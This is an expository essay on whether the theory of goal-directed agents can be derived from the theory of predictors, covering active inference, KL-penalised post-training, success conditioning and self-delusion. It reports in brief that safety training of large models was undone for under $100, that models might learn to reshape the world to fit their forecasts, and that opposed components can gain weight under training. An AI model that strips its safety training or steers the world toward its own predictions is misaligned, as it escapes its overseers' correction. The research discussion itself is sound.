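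### The information term and the dark room

The full theory of the active predictor, called active inference, scores a policy by more than surprise. Its "expected free energy", which the agent tries to make low, is

F(π) = Σ_t E[−log g(x_t)] − Σ_t I(z_t; x_t).

The second sum is new. Its term I(z_t; x_t) is the mutual information between the hidden state of the world and the coming observation, or how much the agent expects that observation to tell it about the state. A utility maximiser seeks information only when it can work out that knowing more will increase its utility later, which may take a great deal of calculation. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for that planning that needs less computation, because the agent values learning directly, one step ahead.

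An invented example shows how the substitute can go wrong. A fair coin lies under a cup. Its result affects nothing else, and looking at it lowers utility by 0.5. A utility maximiser leaves the cup alone. The active-inference agent looks, because it expects to gain log 2, or about 0.69, from the information, which is more than 0.5. Doubling all the utilities raises the loss to 1, so the agent stops looking, even though its preferences over outcomes are unchanged. The information term introduces an exchange rate between information and utility, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not include.

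*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) counts the combination as a strength, since a single formula covers both expected utility theory and Bayesian experimental design, the theory of choosing experiments for what one will learn from them. The designer doesn't have to add an exploration bonus by hand. If g is flat, the agent only experiments. If there is nothing left to learn, or if the differences in utility are very large compared with the possible gains in information, it behaves as a utility maximiser. The theory of agents is thus a limiting case of active inference. But active inference already contains a goal, g, which a system trained only to predict has not been given.

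An old puzzle concerns what happens without g. Suppose an agent measures surprise against its own forecast and has no information term. Its expected surprise is then the entropy of what it is about to observe, which it can lower by going somewhere predictable. A street with a thousand equally likely scenes has an expected surprise of log 1000, or 6.9. A dark, quiet room has almost none, so the agent goes in and stays there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has used this "dark-room problem" against the claim that living things act to reduce surprise, in a passage that *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes: "There's more to life than that."

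Defenders of active inference answer that surprise always depends on a model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, natural selection and learning give an animal prior beliefs, such as an aversion to dehydration, and given those beliefs most animals would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not. The reply works, but it depends entirely on what is normal for the animal under the model, and *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* allows that a model may or may not include darkened rooms.

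In the interview with Filan, Kulveit acknowledged that such a system would by default try to make its environment more predictable, and nothing would drive it to do what evolution needs. Researchers therefore add "fixed priors", a name Kulveit thinks is very unfortunate. For example, an animal may have a fixed belief that its body is warm. If its body is too cold, the belief doesn't change, so the animal can remove the mismatch only by acting. Such a belief is effectively a goal, and it came from evolution rather than from the mathematics of prediction.

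### Weighting a base model by a goal

A different derivation starts from a trained predictor. Let π₀(y) be the probability a base model gives to answer y after some prompt, and let u(y) be the answer's utility. A common aim in post-training is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) u(y) − β KL(π‖π₀).

The first term is expected utility. The second is a charge for moving away from the base model, and the positive number β sets the price. To find the maximum, write down the distribution

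π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(u(y)/β) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of u(y) in J makes the base probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the only optimal policy, and any other policy falls short by exactly β KL(π‖π\*). Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the same optimum by calculus.

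In the example below, the worse of two answers has a base-model probability of 0.9 and a utility of 0, and the better one has a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 1. The second column shows how often the best policy gives the better answer. The other columns repeat the calculation with the better answer's base probability set to one in a million and to zero.

| β | Base probability 0.1 | One in a million | Zero |
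|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.000003 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.05 | more than 0.9999999 | 0.998 | 0 |

As β shrinks, the policy approaches the utility maximiser of the theory of agents. When β is small, the error in the second column is about 9 exp(−1/β), so it falls faster than any power of β. The error in Newtonian mechanics falls only as the square of the speed. Since β has the same units as utility, the dimensionless number that must go to zero is β divided by the utility gap between the best answer and the next best. This ratio corresponds to v/c in the physics. Choosing β also sets the unit that the goal distribution lacked.

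A rarer answer requires a smaller β, but β falls much more slowly than the answer's probability under the base model. To give the better answer 99% of the time, the policy needs a β of about 0.15 if the base model gives that answer a probability of 0.1, and about 0.054 if the probability is one in a million. An answer with zero probability under the base model never appears, whatever its utility, because a policy that gave it any probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the base model.

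Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read π\* as the result of Bayes's rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(u(y)/β) as the evidence. A program can sample from π\* by drawing answers from the base model and discarding some of them. With β at 1 and both utilities lowered by 1, to −1 and 0, it keeps every better answer and keeps each worse one with probability exp(−1), or 0.37. The better answer then makes up 23% of those it keeps, as in the table. The program needs only a predictor and a rule for discarding answers, and at a low enough β its output is close to what a utility maximiser would choose.

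The same procedure shows why a very rare answer is, in practice, impossible to reach. A language model gives every token some probability, so its answers seldom have a base probability of exactly zero. But if an answer's probability is one in a million, a program that draws 10,000 answers has only a 1% chance of drawing it, and training on those draws can't reinforce an answer that isn't among them. Fan's derivation requires the base model to give some probability to everything the new policy might do. In experiments on Qwen3 language models, Fan found that training methods with equally fine-grained feedback changed a model almost identically when the base model covered the good answers well, and that their effects diverged as coverage got worse. Fan also cautions that the algorithms developers use only approximate this objective and need not reach π\*.

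Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the single text with the highest reward. Researchers have seen something similar in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where models trained only for reward became repetitive and less fluent. Korbak and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the objective, because even if one text really were the best, nobody would want a language model that could write only that. They also point out that methods that only minimise a divergence, without maximising reward, work well. On this evidence they suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for describing such training, a conclusion in tension with the reduction. The algebra still holds, but their argument affects where it applies. Useful language models have a moderate β, where the theory of agents is a poor approximation. That theory becomes exact in the limit that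 developers add the KL penalty to avoid. That limit is less of a problem when a task has one right answer, as in a chess puzzle, than when a user wants a story.

### Several steps

So far the agent has made a single choice. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Sergey Levine, 2018) covers plans with several steps. Its method, control as inference, gives each step a yes-or-no variable that stands for "this step was optimal". The variable is "yes" with probability exp(r), where r is the reward for the step and must be zero or negative so that exp(r) is a valid probability. If the result of every action is certain, conditioning on "yes" at every step gives each possible plan a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Finding the best plan then means finding the most probable one.

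The answer is again exact only in the limit as β goes to zero. Suppose eleven routes are equally likely beforehand, one with utility 1 and ten with utility 0.5. At β = 1, conditioning gives the best route a probability of just 14%, because the ten mediocre routes together outweigh it. The probability rises to 94% at β = 0.1 and 99.95% at β = 0.05. In effect, the method assigns each choice a soft maximum of the values that can follow it, and this soft maximum rises with the number of decent options. As β goes to zero, it becomes an ordinary maximum and the equations become the standard ones of reinforcement learning, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes. When results depend on chance, exact conditioning favours good luck as well as good choices, so this derivation holds only where results are certain.

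### Coherence without goals

The formula for π\* also works backwards. For any base model π₀ and any policy π that gives some probability to the same answers, setting u(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) makes π the optimal policy. This is the main reason to doubt that a translation is already a reduction. For example, if the base model splits two answers 90–10 and the new policy splits them evenly, the new policy is optimal for a utility function that puts the second answer 2.2β above the first. This holds whether training, a bug or a random number generator produced the change.

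The twitching creature comes from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who used it to argue that learning that a system is coherent gives us no evidence about whether it pursues goals. A perfect predictor is a good test of this claim because it can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms while wanting nothing in the ordinary sense. Given an input, it prefers the forecast that matches the data, such as 70–30 in the chess trap, to all others. Its utility function therefore ranks its own outputs given its inputs, not states of the world. It will continue a story with the narrator making a fortune or losing it, depending on the opening.

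A system with inconsistent preferences could become coherent in the same way. Suppose it has the circular preferences of the money-pump argument: B over A, C over B and A over C. It could treat "choose B when the offer is A or B" as one preference, "choose A when the offer is A or C" as another, and so on. It would still pay to trade in circles, but it would now be getting what it prefers. This solution is unattractive for people, because their preferences about the world fit together and they would not endorse the result. It may be the simplest solution for a system trained by prediction, because nearly everything the system has learned already has the form "given this input, produce that output", and a new preference about the state of the world would conflict with many of these.

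This utility function is better than the twitching creature's in that it takes one line to state, given the data, and yields the prediction that the system will not give up any accuracy to bring about one state of the world rather than another. People usually want the opposite prediction from the theory of agents, though, and nobody has shown that training produces a predictor of this ideal kind.

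Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on coherence, replies that Shah confuses logic with probability. Coherence may not rule out any behaviour, yet still make some behaviour more likely. A system's coherence depends on its internal preferences and beliefs, and an observer cannot remove a conflict between them by inventing a utility function for the system. In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for coming only in the evenings. If the program just wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has paid an extra dollar for nothing and has a reason to change, even though one can imagine a taste for exactly that sequence.

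Grace expects such repairs to change a system's goals only slightly. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on about twelve, and unlikely to acquire an unrelated desire. It will also get more of what it wanted because it wastes less. The pressure to make these repairs can come from the system itself, its makers, or competition with other systems. Grace does not know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people still make inconsistent choices between Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years.

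Grace's reply seems right for systems that already have preferences about the world, but she grants that the argument may not apply to systems without them. A base model might be one of these, in which case the internal pressure would not affect it and only external pressure would remain. Developers want assistants that do not waste money, and systems that act to keep resources outcompete systems that never do. Those pressures could turn a predictor into an agent, but anyone trying to predict the agent's goals would have to study the developers and the competition.

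### Agents as pooled distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) make the bridge rule a definition. An agent is a probability distribution P_i over a finite set of outcomes, and its utility for outcome o is log P_i(o). They chose the logarithm because training a network to predict maximises the log probability of the data. They then ask when several such agents can combine into one whose distribution P gives every member a higher expected utility than its own distribution does.

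There are two standard ways to combine distributions. A linear pool takes a weighted average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. Lee and colleagues prove the following:

- Under a linear pool, it is impossible for some members to gain and none to lose. The weighted sum of the gains is never positive, because averaging distributions never lowers entropy below the average of their entropies.
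- With only two outcomes, two agents that disagree cannot both gain under a logarithmic pool either. The pool lies between them, and each gains only if it moves towards the outcome that agent already thinks likelier.
- With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit everyone.
- Some sets of agents are incompatible, so that at least one loses whatever the weights.

In an invented example, two diners both gain from logarithmic pooling. The first gives the Italian restaurant 60%, the Thai restaurant 39.99% and the steakhouse 0.01%. The second also gives the Italian restaurant 60%, but gives the Thai restaurant 0.01% and the steakhouse 39.99%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives the Italian restaurant 98%, and each diner's expected utility rises from −0.67 to −0.60. The linear pool gives the Thai restaurant and the steakhouse 20% each, and each diner's expected utility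 falls to −2.33 because each now has a 20% chance of ending up at the restaurant they gave 0.01%.

When the text leaves unclear who is writing, a language model averages the distributions of the possible writers, which is a linear pool. By the first result, this average cannot be a bargain that suits them all. Lee and colleagues point out that a network forms a logarithmic pool when it adds up several contributions before turning them into probabilities, and π\* has the same multiplicative form. They also prove that if training gives more weight to a well-behaved component while keeping the overall distribution almost unchanged, some component opposed to it must gain weight too. This need not happen if training is free to change the model's behaviour.

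The definition treats every forecast as a preference, so a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance counts as favouring rain. But, as janus argued, pretraining gives a network no reason to change the data to match its forecasts. Lee and colleagues describe their results as a baseline that applies if a model has such components, and do not claim to have found any in a trained network.

### What supplies the goal

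*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares language models with active-inference agents. Both have a model that generates expected inputs, and both learn by reducing prediction error. Language models can also act, because users carry out their plans and publish their text. The models of 2023 mostly lacked a quick way to perceive the results, since what a model did after release reached its successors' training data only after a year or so, if at all. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to speed up this feedback for commercial reasons, and predicted that models would then learn to change the world to match their predictions.

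Filan objected in the interview that the loop closes whenever a model reads back a token it has just produced. Kulveit partly agreed, but thought this had little effect because most of training contains no such loop. Filan also asked what corresponds to the fixed priors. Kulveit accepted that pretraining has no real equivalent, and suggested that later training is an attempt to hold some of the model's beliefs fixed, such as what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that these beliefs are very firmly fixed, because people could undo the safety training of very large models for under $100. Kulveit pointed out that a person's fixed priors are present throughout a lifetime of learning, whereas a model has learned most of what it knows before post-training begins.

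In each of these derivations, then, g or u is an input from outside the predictor. There is one case in which the predictor can supply the utility as well as π₀. Let G be a fact about the writer that the base model can judge from the text, for instance that the writer solved the problem. By Bayes's rule,

P(y | G) = P(y) P(G | y) / P(G),

which is π\* with P(y) as the base probability and β log P(G | y) as the utility. The utility of an answer is now something the predictor has learned from data, namely how likely a writer who gives that answer is to have succeeded. Somebody still has to choose the condition. The same base model can also continue the text on the assumption that the writer failed, and its log loss gives no reason to prefer one request to the other.

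## Proofs and tests on predicting what successful agents do

The most direct way to turn a predictor into an agent is to predict, at each step, what someone in that situation would have done given that they went on to succeed, and then take that action. Researchers call this success conditioning. It only forecasts an action and does not search for the best one.

Developers already use prediction of successful behavior in post-training. They have a language model write many answers, keep those that a person or program marks as good, and train the model to imitate them. Game-playing networks called Decision Transformers use a variant, learning to predict each action from the game so far and the score the player eventually got. To make the network play well, a user enters a high score and carries out the actions the network predicts.

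### What one step achieves

Let π₀ be the policy that produced the data, and let R = 1 mean that an attempt ended in success. The success-conditioned policy in state s is

π₊(a | s) = P(a | s, R = 1) = π₀(a | s) Q(s, a) / V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a and then following π₀, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions π₀ might take. Actions that succeed more often than average gain probability, and the others lose probability. A network trained with log loss only on the successful attempts will approximate π₊.

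Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that π₊ also exactly maximises a first-order estimate of the gain in success, subject to a limit on how far the policy moves from π₀. The estimate counts the benefit of better choices in the states π₀ already visits. The distance is the χ² divergence, the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under π₀. The data determine the limit, so nobody has to set it by hand.

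The proof also shows that, at every state, the relative gain from the new choice equals the χ² divergence between the two policies, and that both equal the variance of Q across π₀'s actions divided by V². Russo calls this last quantity action-influence because it measures how much the choice of action affects success. For a single choice, the new success rate is Σ π₀Q²/V, which exceeds V by Var(Q)/V, a relative gain of Var(Q)/V².

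Russo's example is a machine with two arms. The first pays out 49.5% of the time and the second 50.5%, and π₀ pulls each half the time. One step of conditioning gives the arms probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, so the success rate becomes 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. A utility maximiser would always pull the second arm and succeed 50.5% of the time, so the step closes only 1% of the gap between 50% and 50.5%. The action-influence is 0.0001, which equals the relative gain, 0.00005/0.5.

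Each repetition of the step multiplies the odds in favour of the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so it takes about 230 repetitions to put 99% of the probability on that arm. Rare actions also take many rounds to become likely, because conditioning multiplies an action's probability by Q/V, which can't exceed 1/V. If π₀ succeeds half the time, an action it takes once in a million attempts needs at least 20 rounds to become nearly certain, even if it always works.

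When an attempt involves several choices, the true relative gain from each state is at least the action-influence there, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. A real network only approximates π₊, but Russo shows that if its log loss on successful attempts exceeds the minimum by Δ, its success rate is within √(MΔ/2) of π₊'s. M is 1 when the result of every action is fully determined, as when a model adds tokens to a text, and can be larger when results are partly random.

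The bound gives the kind of explicit error limit a reduction needs, though it is often loose. The excess loss Δ is summed over a whole text. If Δ is 0.02, the success rate is within 10 percentage points of π₊'s. But an excess of only 0.001 per token adds up to a Δ of 1 over 1,000 tokens, which allows a difference of up to 71 points.

### Predictor-policy incoherence

The two-armed machine shows that one step may bring only a small improvement. In a game with several moves, one step can also make the best opening less likely than before. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which a player lays three cards in turn, each a diamond or a heart. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best plan. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses.

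Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Those who start with a heart win half the time. Those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, because most of them later play a heart and lose. The overall success rate is 3/8. Among the winners, 1/3 started with a diamond, so a perfect predictor conditioned on winning plays a diamond first with probability 1/3, down from 1/2 in the training data.

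After a first diamond, the conditioned player always wins, because every winner who started that way played two more. Its success rate is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Training a new predictor on this player's games and conditioning it on winning doubles the odds of a first diamond, and each repetition of this process doubles them again.

| Rounds of conditioning | Chance of a diamond first | Success rate |
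|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The player in the second row would win every time if it opened with a diamond, but it usually opens with a heart. It chooses its first card as if a random player were going to choose the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The predictor already models its data correctly, so a larger network or more games of the same kind would not fix the problem.

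Incoherence accounts for half of the gap between the first round's success rate of 2/3 and a perfect rate of 1. If the forecast for the first card had assumed the conditioned player's own later moves, a diamond would have had probability 2/3 and the success rate would have been 5/6. The other half of the gap comes from the caution seen in the two-armed machine, where conditioning makes good actions more likely but does not guarantee the best one.

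Adding a few experts to the data changes little. If one player in a hundred always plays three diamonds and the rest play at random, the chance of a diamond first rises only from 33% to 35%. That chance exceeds one half when experts make up more than a ninth of the players. With equal numbers of experts and random players, the predictor opens with a diamond 82% of the time after one round of conditioning and wins 91% of games. The error shrinks as the players in the data become more skilled and, separately, with more rounds of retraining.

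Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by conditioning a policy on success and adding up, over all states, the KL divergence of the conditioned policy from the original. This measure captures more than their verbal description, since the two-armed machine has no later moves but its incoherence is still slightly above zero. A policy that pulls the worse arm almost every time has almost no incoherence, so a low value does not show that a policy is good. The value can also rise from one round to the next. At the first card, it is 0.057 for the random players, then 0.059, 0.057 and 0.044 in the next three rounds.

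The account does predict the direction of the failure, as a reduction should. Agents simulated this way will avoid plans that need several good moves in a row if most people who started such plans botched them. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might use this for safety, by choosing training data that lead a powerful predictor to simulate agents with mistaken beliefs about what they can do.

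### Failure through luck

In the card game, a winner who opened with a diamond earned the win. In other settings many winners were lucky, and someone who imitates their actions "cannot re-create the luck", as Russo puts it. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the problem with three actions that appear equally often in the data. The first is safe and always returns 1. The second is a gamble that returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. The third is a gamble that never returns exactly 1.

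A predictor conditioned on a return of 1 never takes the third action, but it takes the first gamble a third of the time, because a third of the attempts that returned 1 were lucky gambles. It could have averaged 1, but its average return is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

This does not contradict Russo's guarantee. If success means "returned exactly 1", conditioning raises the success rate from 1/2 to 5/6, but this definition ignores the size of the losses. In this example, repetition would raise the average return to 0.89 after five rounds, because the odds in favour of the safe action double with each round.

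Repetition cannot help if the target is worse. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) describe a choice between a sure return slightly below 1, say 0.99, and a small chance, say 1%, of exactly 1. Conditioning on a return of 1 always selects the gamble. The safe action then has zero probability, so no later round can restore it.

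To fix this, Russo rescales returns to run from 0 to 1 and counts each attempt as a success with a probability equal to its return. The safe action then succeeds 99% of the time and the gamble 1% of the time, so one step of conditioning gives the safe action a probability of 0.99. The trip to Bangkok got its utility of 0.75 in the same way. This method provides another bridge rule, under which the utility of an outcome is the probability that it counts as a success.

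Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, a conditioned predictor can reliably reach a goal if and only if conditioning on that goal leaves the probabilities of the environment's responses unchanged. Winning a lottery fails this test, because among the people who won, every draw was favourable. Their method, ESPER, sorts recorded attempts into groups so that knowing an attempt's group gives no information about how chance events turned out, and then conditions on a group's average return.

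They tested this against Decision Transformers on tasks with a strong element of chance:

- In the gambling task, with 100,000 random steps as data, the Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02, and ESPER reached the maximum of 1.
- In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, the Decision Transformer won 57% of games at its best setting, ESPER 81%, and a standard method that estimates the value of each action 70%.

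Increasing the 2048 data from 5% of the set to all 5 million steps did not improve the Decision Transformer.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out conditions under which a single step is nearly optimal even though it conditions on a return. In their setting, an attempt has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1.

- The data must contain the requested return. At least a fraction α of attempts from each starting state must have achieved it.
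- The environment must be almost deterministic. Each action has one usual result, and departs from it with a probability of at most ε.
- The target must be consistent, so that after each step the user asks for the original return minus what the agent has already received.

For a suitable target, the policy's average return is then within ε(1/α + 3)H² of the best possible. With 10 steps (H), a 10% chance of the requested return (α) and one surprise in 10,000 actions (ε), the shortfall is at most 0.13 out of a possible 10. If only one attempt in a thousand achieved the requested return, the bound would rise to about 10 and guarantee nothing. When ε is zero and the target is the best achievable return, the policy is optimal.

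The second condition holds perfectly when a model writes text alone, because adding a token always has the same result, but it does not hold perfectly in conversations or in tasks where a program calls outside tools.

Even in a deterministic environment, meeting the first condition can require very many recorded attempts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task of H steps in which the better opening leads to a stretch where the people in the data seldom take the rewarded action. Every ordinary total reward is therefore more common after the worse opening. Only totals above H/2 indicate the better opening, and at most one attempt in 10^(H/2) achieves them, or one in ten billion when H is 20.

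A conditioned predictor is also poor at combining the good parts of different attempts. For example, its data might cover two groups of travellers who change trains at the same station. One group always takes a fast train and then a slow one, and the other does the reverse, so nobody takes two fast trains. If the predictor is conditioned on the best recorded total travel time and the first train was fast, the remaining time matches the slow second train, so the predictor chooses that train over the fast one.

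Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, drop the consistency condition. At each step, their method looks up the best result anyone in the data achieved from the current state onwards and uses it as the target. At the station, the target is the result of taking the fast train. They prove that this never does worse than a consistent target in their setting, and that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support. But searching for the best remaining result adds a small piece of optimisation to plain prediction.

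### Repeated retraining

For a single choice, the effect of repetition has a simple formula. After k rounds,

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) Q(a)^k = π₀(a) exp(k log Q(a)).

This is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with log Q as the utility and β = 1/k, where k is the number of rounds. The policy therefore approaches the utility maximiser as k grows. Two equally good actions keep the ratio of probabilities they had under π₀. The theory of predictors determines that ratio, which the theory of agents leaves unspecified.

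Convergence is harder to prove when the agent makes several choices in sequence, because each round also changes what happens later. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved convergence for an older reinforcement learning method whose update is the same as success conditioning. Douglas and colleagues proved convergence for tasks with a fixed number of steps, a success or failure at the end, and a starting policy that gives every action some probability.

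*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) covers a wider class of tasks and gives explicit convergence rates. Its theorem applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions, in which the current state contains everything relevant to the future. Every policy must have a finite, well-defined value, which holds if later rewards are discounted by a fixed factor or if the task can end from any state under any policy. The starting policy, π₀, must also have some chance of reward from every state, although states where it has none can be removed first. Under these conditions, the policy's value never falls from one round to the next, and it converges to the best value that any policy can achieve using only actions π₀ sometimes takes.

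That last restriction is permanent, as it was under the KL penalty. In practice, each round uses a finite sample, so a rare action can disappear from the data by chance and never return. Brun and Sun's proof, like the other convergence proofs, assumes exact values for every action.

For a single choice, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best value grows only as log(1/ε), though the constant is large if the second-best action is almost as good. On the two-armed machine, the formula guarantees a success rate within 0.0001 of the best after 461 rounds, but 230 are enough.

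For long tasks in which later rewards count for less, the theorem still guarantees convergence to the optimum, but its bound on the speed is much weaker. The number of rounds is at most a constant times 1/ε^p, where p depends on the task and can be very large. Suppose each step's delay reduces a reward by 10%, and from every state the best action is worth at least half the maximum at the start. Then p is about 98 in one explicit version of the bound. If π₀ also divides its choices evenly between two actions, coming within 0.1 of the optimum could take about 10⁹⁹ rounds. Value iteration, the textbook method for computing the best policy, needs 22. These are upper limits, and the card game shows that success conditioning can be far quicker.

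All of this assumes one fixed goal. Convergence can fail when a single predictor serves many goals and each round pools the data from all of them. Suppose the north road leads to town A 80% of the time and to town B otherwise, and the south road does the reverse. A driver who takes the right road for each town arrives 80% of the time. A predictor is then trained on equal numbers of these trips meant for each town, and it learns which road was taken given the town reached. Of the trips that ended in A, 80% took the north road and 20% took the south road, so a driver heading for A who chooses roads at those rates arrives only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

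*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) traces such losses to the pooling, which averages the policies for different goals before the conditioning improves them. The paper proves that in some tasks the resulting policy gets worse in every round. With only one goal, there is nothing to average, so the usual guarantees hold.

In the road example, the damage depends on how much chance is involved. If each road were 99% reliable, the success rate would fall only from 99% to 98%. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this to a family of methods that includes Decision Transformers retrained on their own play. In nearly deterministic environments, repeated retraining ends close to the best policy. The paper proves this for two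 special cases, and for all finite environments if each round also mixes in some random actions. In less deterministic environments, a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can make the success rate jump.

### A test on tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a Decision Transformer with 2.68 million parameters. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. They then recorded 10,000 games in which the network moved first and was conditioned on winning, trained it further on those games, and repeated the process. The scores below are averages over four runs, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

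| | Conditioned on winning, moving first | Conditioned, moving second | Unconditioned, moving first | Unconditioned, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 0.573 | 0.333 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.328 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 0.768 | 0.318 |

Conditioning alone improved play considerably. For the player moving first, the first round of retraining added another 0.11, and the second added only 0.01. A perfect player moving first would beat a random opponent nearly every time, so the network was still well short of the optimum when the experiment stopped. Measured incoherence for the player moving first fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a fall only in the limit, but it means the experiment supports the claim that retraining improves play and leaves open whether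 lower incoherence was the reason.

### Where the optimisation comes from

A policy trained once to predict what successful agents do generally falls short of a utility maximiser. Repeated retraining brings it closer to the maximiser when there is a single goal that the starting policy can already reach. Whether this counts as deriving the theory of agents from the theory of predictors depends on what the repetition adds.

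Each round on its own is ordinary prediction. The network lowers its log loss on a set of examples and is given no utility function. But minimizing log loss on a fixed dataset gives no reason for a second round. All the improvement comes from selecting the successes, because an ideal predictor retrained on its own unselected output would already match that data perfectly and would not change.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that selection can optimise a model for a reward without anyone intending it. Users of image generators such as Midjourney typically get four pictures for each prompt and choose one to enlarge. Some of the chosen pictures end up in the training data of later models. Ferbach and colleagues assume that users favour pictures with a higher reward, and prove that repeatedly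 training only on the chosen pictures raises the expected reward to the highest level the first model could produce. With many pictures to choose from, t rounds of this training have the same effect as optimising the reward with a KL penalty of β = 1/t. Variety disappears because the model keeps only pictures with the top reward. If each round also includes real data, the reward still rises above its starting level, but the model stays within a bounded distance of the original.

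No programmer writes down an objective in this case, and the model has no access to one. The optimisation still comes from outside the predictor, from the preferences of the people who choose the pictures. Biologists use the same equation, π_{k+1} = π_k Q/V, for types in a population that reproduce at different rates, and nobody would expect to predict which types spread by knowing only how inheritance works.

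Russo's comparison with reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. Suppose a developer collects new attempts after every small adjustment to the network, instead of training on one batch until the loss stops falling. Each adjustment then goes in exactly the same direction as it would under REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and only the step size differs. Russo interprets this as placing REINFORCE within the framework of success conditioning, though the mathematics is equally consistent with the reverse. Either way, anyone who regards reinforcement learning as an addition to the theory of predictors has to regard repeated success conditioning as one too.

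The case for keeping the repetition inside the theory is strongest for a task like the card game. A perfect predictor of the random players gives the right chance of winning after three diamonds. Someone could therefore run every round on games generated by the predictor, without any real ones, and reach the same policy. A person would still have to choose winning as the condition and decide to repeat the process, but all the information about how to win would come from the predictor. This works because the predictor had access to everything the random players acted on. If the players had known something hidden from it, the predictor could treat its own generated actions as evidence of that hidden fact, an error called self-delusion. Its simulated wins would then no longer match real ones.

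## Proofs and tests on predictors whose outputs become actions

When a trader with inside knowledge buys a stock, an onlooker can infer that the price is about to rise. A predictor trained on records of such trades learns the same inference, and still makes it after sampling a purchase itself, without any inside knowledge. This error is called self-delusion, and *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) works out when it occurs and how to prevent it. A forecast can also change the event it describes, as when a published warning of a bank run starts one. In both cases the prediction is also an action, and mathematics that is correct for an onlooker gives a wrong or ambiguous answer.

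### Observing a trade and making one

In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a stock is equally likely to rise or fall. An expert who knows which will happen buys before a rise and sells before a fall, so every trade makes a profit. The records include the trades and profits but not what the expert knew. A perfect predictor of these records assigns a probability of one half each to buying and selling, and predicts a certain profit after either. If a program samples a trade from the predictor and carries it out, the predictor still predicts a certain profit, but the trade makes a profit only half the time.

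The theory of causation has separate notation for the two situations. P(profit | buy) is the probability of a profit given that someone saw the expert buy. P(profit | do(buy)) is the probability of a profit if someone buys regardless of the hidden facts. Write θ for the hidden direction of the price. Then

P(profit | buy) = Σ_θ P(profit | θ, buy) P(θ | buy) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1,

P(profit | do(buy)) = Σ_θ P(profit | θ, buy) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

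The formulas differ only in the weights on θ. A purchase shows that the price will rise when the expert makes it, but not when it is made at random. P(profit | buy) = 1 is correct for the records, so more records or a larger network would not remove the error.

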